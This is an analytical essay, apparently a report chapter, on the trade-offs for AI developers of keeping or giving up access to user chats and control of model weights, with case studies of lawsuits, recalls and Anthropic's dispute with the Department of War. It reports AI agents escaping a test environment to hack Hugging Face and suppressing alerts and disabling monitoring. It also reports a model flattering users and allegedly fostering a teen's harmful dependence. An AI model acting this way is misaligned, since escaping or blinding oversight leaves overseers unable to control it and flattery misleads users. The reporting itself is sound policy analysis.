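Moxie Marlinspike objects to this kind of monitoring altogether. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded in October 2026 and published by Conversations with Tyler as *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance*, he said that AI companies are building "a machinery of mass surveillance" larger and more efficient than any in history. Constantin reports that he said they score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst to human reviewers.

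Marlinspike would monitor the models instead. A laboratory would train a set of narrow models, each to recognize one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check its general models. Cowen asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts, and mentioned the recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marlinspike said it does.

His proposal suits that case well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and hacked Hugging Face. No customer had asked them to, so reading customers' chats would not have helped OpenAI stop them. The proposal suits Tumbler Ridge and the Chinese hackers less well, because the danger in those cases came largely from the user.

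A narrow model that checks whether ChatGPT is helping to plan a shooting still has to process what the user wrote, but how intrusive that is depends on what the model can do with the result. If it runs in sealed hardware and can only block the reply, no employee learns anything about the user. If it also reports the account to staff, the result is close to the system Marlinspike opposes. Developers can answer that blocking a reply is not enough, because a determined user will rephrase the question or open another account. Marlinspike might accept that some of these users will get through. The summary of his interview on Conversations with Tyler mentions his view that law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect.

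### Repairing a model after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised foolish plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and acknowledged that its tests had not caught the problem. Because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company could restore the earlier version for everyone.

WhatsApp can repair its app after release without reading anyone's messages, but AI developers have a greater need to repair their models. Engineers can inspect a messaging app's code line by line, whereas nobody can fully predict a model's behaviour by examining its weights, so some faults appear only when millions of people use the model. A developer that could not change a released model would have to find every serious fault beforehand.

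This is a strong reason to keep control of the weights but a weaker one to keep access to conversations, since users reported the flattery. But users may enjoy some faults that harm them. A user who likes being told he is a genius is unlikely to complain, and the developer may discover the problem only by reading the model's replies to him.

### Rivals that copy the model

A competitor can come close to learning how to build a chatbot by sending it messages, which it could not do with WhatsApp. In a method called distillation, the competitor sends a leading model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves much of the expense of working out how to produce such answers.

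In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax, and said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, but they show what Anthropic watches for.

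Anthropic could learn some of this from payment details, network addresses and the volume of requests, which it would still see if it ran Claude in sealed hardware. The content of the questions makes the pattern much clearer, because ordinary customers do not use thousands of accounts to ask for the same kind of step-by-step reasoning. Control of the weights matters even more, because a rival that has them does not need to imitate the model.

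### Lawsuits over harm

American law generally shields a messaging company from liability for what its users write to each other. Courts have not settled whether this protection covers text a model writes, so an AI developer may have to defend its model's output in court, whether or not anyone at the company has read it.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions. The claims include wrongful death, negligence and defective design. If the parents can prove these claims, OpenAI would gain little by saying it never saw the conversations, and not seeing them would have left it no chance to intervene.

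The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits combine this kind of claim with one that depends on what OpenAI saw. Families who sued in April 2026 allege that GPT-4o played a crucial role in the attack, according to Michigan Public (2026). They also allege that the system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities, and that management chose only to deactivate the account. The shooter then opened a second one. Teachers, students and a principal sued in September, accusing OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

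Later that month the province of British Columbia also sued. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* and Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) both describe a complaint centred on the failure to notify the police.

A developer that could not read chats would escape most of the second claim. This is AI developers' best legal argument for self-binding. The developer would still face the first claim, and might do worse on it, since plaintiffs could present the design as a decision not to look. New Mexico made that argument about Messenger, and the case against a chatbot is stronger because the company's own product would have written half the conversation.

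Other plaintiffs want developers to use more of their power. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes the case of a woman, suing as Doe, who says she told OpenAI that a user was stalking her. She alleges that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the account. The man was later arrested and charged with four felonies. OpenAI could act on such a report without reading chats by default, but only if it had the power to cut off the user, which it would not have over someone running a published model at home.

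California is suing OpenAI for controlling its models too little. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The Los Angeles Times reported that he blames inadequate safeguards. He wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from risky practices (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His complaint mentions OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

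OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bonta as counting the attack among "80 known incidents". The court has not ruled, but a developer that had deliberately given up the ability to monitor or stop its agents would find such a lawsuit much harder to defend.

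### Regulators that expect a recall

Governments have asked messaging firms for messages, but they now ask AI developers to limit or remove the product itself. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

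The European Union has put a similar power into law. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. A provider can fully comply only if it still controls the copies of the model.

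American wiretap law excuses a phone company from decrypting calls if it does not hold the key. Neither the June order nor the European act gives a comparable benefit to a developer that cannot recall its model. The act exempts some openly published models from certain paperwork, but not the most capable ones, which it classes as posing systemic risk. A developer that gives up control of a powerful model is therefore likely to face more retaliation (R in the inequality) than Apple did. Encrypting users' conversations while keeping control of the model should provoke less retaliation.

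### The invented example again

Suppose an AI developer faces the same figures as the imaginary messaging firm, except that access to conversations is worth $30 million a year instead of $9 million. The costs of binding rise from $14 million to $35 million while the benefits stay at $15 million, so the developer would lose $20 million by binding itself, whereas the messaging firm would gain $1 million.

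To break even, the developer would need $28 million of added demand, or 14% more customers instead of 4%. If the increase stays at 4% and the other figures are unchanged, binding makes sense only if access is worth less than $10 million. If ordinary encryption could prevent most of the damage from theft, giving up the keys would save the developer $1 million rather than $4 million, and it would lose $23 million overall.

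A developer that also gave up the power to recall a model would face another yearly cost, equal to the chance of a serious fault that year multiplied by the damage it would have to pay for and could have prevented by a prompt recall. If that chance is 1% and the damage is $1 billion, the power of recall is worth $10 million a year.

The $30 million is also invented, and outsiders don't have the figures to replace it. They would need to know how much worse a model becomes without consumers' chats and how many customers the developer would lose as a result. They would also need to know what it costs to run large models in sealed hardware, what share of serious misuse a developer finds only by reading conversations, and how many people would switch to a private chatbot. One clue is that OpenAI has offered some business customers free use of its models if they share their prompts and the replies.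 The value of that free use is a rough minimum for what OpenAI expects to gain from those conversations, though business conversations may be worth more or less than consumers' chats.

### Developers that publish their weights

Control is not indispensable to AI developers, since many publish their models' weights even though anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

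Meta published most of its Llama models from 2023 onwards. Mark Zuckerberg explained in July 2024 that giving models away did not hurt Meta's revenue as it would for a company whose business depended on selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's platform, as Meta depends on Apple's. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In China, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their main models, and Alibaba publishes much of its Qwen family, which can bring customers to its cloud computing business. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that openness is more cultural than commercial and that it helps to attract talented people.

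Publishing a model also reassures customers, as Farrell and Gallini described for second-sourcing. A business that builds its product on a published model can run the model on its own machines or hire another company to host it, so it need not fear a sudden price rise or a withdrawal like the one that cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026. A developer that is behind its rivals gains the most from this reassurance and loses the least by letting others copy its work.

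OpenAI has released the weights of some models but kept its strongest ones on its own servers. In August 2025 it published two models called gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since 2019. It had delayed them a month earlier for more safety tests, and Altman said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Because OpenAI could not recall the models after release, its engineers first trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They judged that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk.

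Publishing model weights has become more common, especially in China, and a company that had avoided it for six years now does it too. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still kept the weights of their best models to themselves in late 2026, and the best published models, which were Chinese, were some months behind. Developers seem willing to give up control when they earn their money elsewhere, or when a model is not their best.

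### Whether control is a burden or a safety measure

Control can also hurt the developer that has it. The Commerce Department's order worked because Anthropic could obey it, just as a robber's threat works on a driver who can open the lock. The Pentagon has pressed Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. Storing chats also exposes developers to orders to disclose them, and Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* describes a recent example. The public also blames a company more for a disaster it could have prevented, as OpenAI has found.

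This argument is sound for conversations, because a company that doesn't have the data can't hand it over. It is weaker for models, because a government that couldn't order a recall could still forbid the release. Apple didn't need anyone's permission to sell locked phones, but if Lawfare's analysis is right, the developer of a leading model already needs permission in practice. Saying that nobody could ever withdraw the model would make that permission harder to get.

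Many people who work on AI safety would keep the power to correct a model even if it earned the developer nothing. Unlike a locked phone, an AI agent may pursue a task in ways its maker did not foresee, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If training can go wrong in ways that tests miss, a design that prevents later correction makes the mistake permanent. Microsoft took this position in a draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal. Models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

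Microsoft also sells AI, and a seller needs control to charge for its product and protect it from copying. Keeping control therefore usually serves both safety and profit, which makes a company's sincerity hard to judge except in particular decisions where the two diverge. Anthropic lost business over its retention rule for Fable 5, which suggests that its concern about misuse was genuine. Its decision to keep consumers' chats for five years is harder to interpret, because Anthropic expected the data to improve both its safeguards and its models' coding skills.

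The safety argument justifies less access than developers now keep. A developer could retain the power to stop and repair its models, run them on sealed hardware with automated checks on their behaviour, and read a conversation only when a user reported it. It would miss some dangerous users and give up most of the training data it gets from users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not run their main chatbots this way.

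## How customers, governments and courts have treated limits built into AI models

A developer can keep control of its model and still train the model to refuse certain requests, including some from the developer itself. Customers might pay more for such a model if they fear that the developer could turn it against them, or less because a model that refuses its maker may refuse them too. The main test so far of how buyers react to a developer's limits came in 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to shut Anthropic out of military work because the company would not lift two restrictions on the use of Claude.

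### Orders a model should refuse from its own developer

In January 2026 Anthropic published a long document that it calls a constitution and uses to train Claude. Anthropic asks Claude to trust the company more than it trusts businesses or users, but not to obey it in everything. If Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical, Claude should object and decline to help. The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one against helping any person or group, including Anthropic, to seize extreme and illegitimate power.

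People who tried to seize power have needed soldiers, officials and employees to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refused. Anthropic's main reason for wanting Claude to refuse such orders is that this check would disappear if AI systems did the work instead. Refusal also protects against people who pretend to be Anthropic to manipulate Claude, since a model that obeyed anything sent in the company's name would be easy to misuse.

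Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as a conscientious objector would, by declining to take part. Claude should not lie to the company, sabotage its work or try to escape. It may openly disagree with a decision to pause or retrain it, but should not resist. Anthropic therefore keeps its power to correct or withdraw the model, and it can also rewrite Claude's constitution. The constitution covers only the Claude models that Anthropic offers generally, and the company acknowledges that some models it trains for specialized purposes do not fully fit it.

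OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2026 revision is based on faithfulness to human intent, meaning that the model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI ranked its own rules above the instructions of businesses and users, told the model not to pursue the company's revenue as a goal, and listed mass surveillance among the harms its models should never help with. The Model Spec relies mainly on OpenAI to set proper boundaries, whereas Anthropic also asks its model to judge some of the company's orders.

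Neither document binds its company tightly, because the company can rewrite it and retrain the model. Schelling's house buyer had a stronger commitment because he could make his bet with someone else. Trained refusal is more useful against individuals inside the company. An executive who wanted Claude's help with a crime would have to get the model retrained, which takes more people and leaves more evidence than typing an instruction.

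Outsiders can only test whether a model would refuse improper orders from its developer. They can send it many improper orders and count the refusals, but they can't prove that it would refuse in an untested situation. That makes the limit hard to advertise, and there is little sign so far that customers choose a model because it would refuse its developer.

In 2025 Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. A refusal in the public version of a model therefore does not guarantee that every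 customer's version will refuse too.

### Two restrictions and a $200 million agreement

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the department permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

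Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. The prohibitions limited what the customer could do but did not limit Anthropic's own powers, so they were not self-binding designs. The dispute is relevant here because it soon turned to what Anthropic could do to the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing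 law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, later pointed out that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

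Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Yet Under Secretary Emil Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei, and wrote to him on 4 March, "I think we are very close here."

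Michael did have some grounds for concern. He said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. A military commander could still reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions.

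### From the kill switch to the next version

In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Later in March he told CNBC that the department could not accept a supplier's policy preferences "baked into the model", and named Claude's constitution as one source of them. A developer needs access to a model to disable it while it is in use, but can train preferences into it long before the customer receives it.

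Anthropic answered the first charge much as Apple had answered warrants for its newer phones. It told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that once the department has deployed Claude, Anthropic has no access to it and no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

According to evidence in the California case, Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors and has no further part in running it. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The department and outside cloud companies test the new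 model before anyone uses it in operations.

The government did not rebut this evidence, and its lawyers in California backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. They argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before deployment to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract said. Parloff, covering the hearing for Lawfare, reported that the government worried about undisclosed guardrails based on the company's private morality.

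Lin concluded from this argument that if the danger lay in training, Anthropic could not have removed it by accepting the department's terms. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular.

Anthropic could not reach deployed copies of Claude, but this protected it much less than Apple's inability to unlock phones protected Apple. A phone that Apple cannot unlock stays locked without Apple doing anything more, and police who want its contents do not need a newer model to get them. The Department of War wanted each better version of Claude as it appeared. Anthropic would train those versions, so its lack of access to the current copy did not limit its influence over the next.

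Testing reduces the risk. If, to use an invented figure, the department's tests caught nine in ten hidden restrictions, a supplier that hid one would have a 90% chance of losing its clearance, its contracts and its reputation. These are a large hostage, in Raub's terms, and few companies would risk that much over a point of policy. But a military buyer may refuse to accept even a small chance that a system will fail in combat. Restrictions that take effect only in rare circumstances would also be the hardest to find.

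Claude's constitution should give the department some reassurance, because Claude is supposed to refuse orders such as a secret instruction from Anthropic to sabotage a customer. But the department had no way to verify that Claude Gov would refuse, and Michael treated the constitution as part of the problem.

A licence to retrain Claude would have addressed his objection better. With its own copy of the weights and permission to change them, the department could have tried to train out any refusal it disliked. But Anthropic would have lost control of that copy and faced a greater risk of the weights being stolen, and the department would still have depended on Anthropic for the next model.

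### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole jurisdiction over one of the two laws. It won in California on 27 August 2026 and lost in Washington, D.C., on 25 September.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
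| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models | Undisputed, and it undermined the government's fear of sabotage | Not decisive, because Anthropic trains each new version |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
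| Advance notice | The government owed Anthropic a hearing first | The need for speed justified a hearing afterwards, and any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech, and she relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly explained his refusal. She also noted that the department had praised Claude for two years while the same restrictions were in force. She wrote that the department was still free to choose another supplier, but not to impose these wider penalties.

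In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The 2018 act covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, which the majority read to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling it. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

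The majority treated the kill switch the same way. Anthropic might be unable to access a deployed model, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a replacement, and the judges did not think the military could make do with systems "trapped in amber". The point about new versions is correct but applies equally to OpenAI, Google and every other company that trains the models it sells. On this reasoning, Anthropic differed only in refusing to agree to the department's terms.

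Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she read all these terms as describing subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She did not believe Congress meant the act to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The trade association CCIA supported Anthropic in the case, and its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly argues that the ruling confuses ordinary licensing terms with hostile acts.

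The two rulings contradict each other less than their results suggest, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the law she was applying. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin's account seems to fit the sequence of events better, because a department that truly feared sabotage would be very unlikely to keep negotiating a contract the day after the designation. The majority could reply that the department would have welcomed Anthropic back at any time if the company had accepted the term, which suggests that the term was what mattered.

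Anthropic's restrictions were fully visible, as Schelling's condition requires, but under the D.C. Circuit majority's definition, that visibility made it easy to designate the company a risk. This is an uncomfortable result for a developer considering a limit. A supplier that did not disclose its models' tendencies would have attracted less attention, though it would have been in far more trouble if the department had found them.

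Neither ruling is final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

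In California, the government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had already appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What the refusal cost

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic stood to lose much more if its other customers left, because Hegseth's announcement covered every company that works for the military. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at the argument in May, Anthropic said a government that dislikes a model can simply not buy it. Anthropic would then have lost one customer, whereas the designation also put pressure on its other customers to leave.

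More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that if the full restrictions stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other department-related clients, and that its total revenue in 2026 could fall by billions of dollars.

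Anthropic made these forecasts while asking for an injunction, so it had a reason to stress the danger, and the injunction it won on 26 March limited the damage. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, describing the financial risk to one private company as "relatively contained" compared with the danger of interfering in military procurement during a conflict. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

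All of this counts toward R, the expected retaliation in the inequality. If a developer thinks a refusal carries a 10% chance of losing $2 billion in revenue, the expected loss is $200 million, the most Anthropic's agreement could have paid. The 10% and the $2 billion are guesses, but they show why the threat to third parties was so effective. A developer willing to give up one government contract may still hesitate to risk its other business.

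The government's need for Anthropic's technology limited the harm to the company. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. A developer with one of the best models can apparently refuse a powerful customer and keep some of that customer's business, but a weaker company might not have survived the same treatment.

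### Consumers, rivals and investors

Many consumers sided with Anthropic. On the weekend after the president's order, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT. Sensor Tower estimated that nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on 28 February as on the day before.

They were reacting partly to OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but said that the agreement still respected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it would run its own safety software. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called this software "safety theater". Sam Altman soon conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit language about surveillance.

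If OpenAI described the agreement accurately, the department accepted safety software run by one supplier but designated another supplier a risk, even though that supplier had no access to its deployed model. Fear of technical interference alone does not easily explain this. The department seems to have objected more to a supplier claiming final authority over lawful uses, and perhaps to its doing so in public.

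Replacing one large customer would take a great many consumers. At $20 a month, about 417,000 new subscribers would bring in $100 million a year, the most that Anthropic's agreement could have paid. Replacing $2 billion would take more than eight million subscribers, before the cost of serving them. Downloads of a free app are a poor guide to how many people would subscribe. People may also have installed Claude because they disliked the president, or because it was in the news. And they were rewarding Anthropic for standing up to a government, so the downloads don't show what they would pay for a model that could refuse Anthropic's own instructions.

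Support from people who work in the industry may be more valuable. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. So did retired military officers, 149 former judges and Alan Rozenshtein, who had described technology companies as surveillance intermediaries years before. AI developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, and a company whose rivals' employees defend it in court probably has an advantage in hiring them, though nobody has measured it.

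Anthropic also had to persuade investors, because it filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public. A company that does so must disclose its material risks, and a policy that has already lost it a government customer is plainly one. Anthropic told the California court that dropping the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This gives them more freedom to turn down profitable work, and people who buy the shares know this in advance.

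Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation is a weak guarantee that it will refuse again. Under Delaware law, directors decide how to balance profit against the public purpose, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue them over it. A majority of the voting shares can also approve dropping that purpose. Anthropic has added a trust that can choose most of the directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees could support another costly refusal, but they are not obliged to, and outside shareholders could now lose money if they do.
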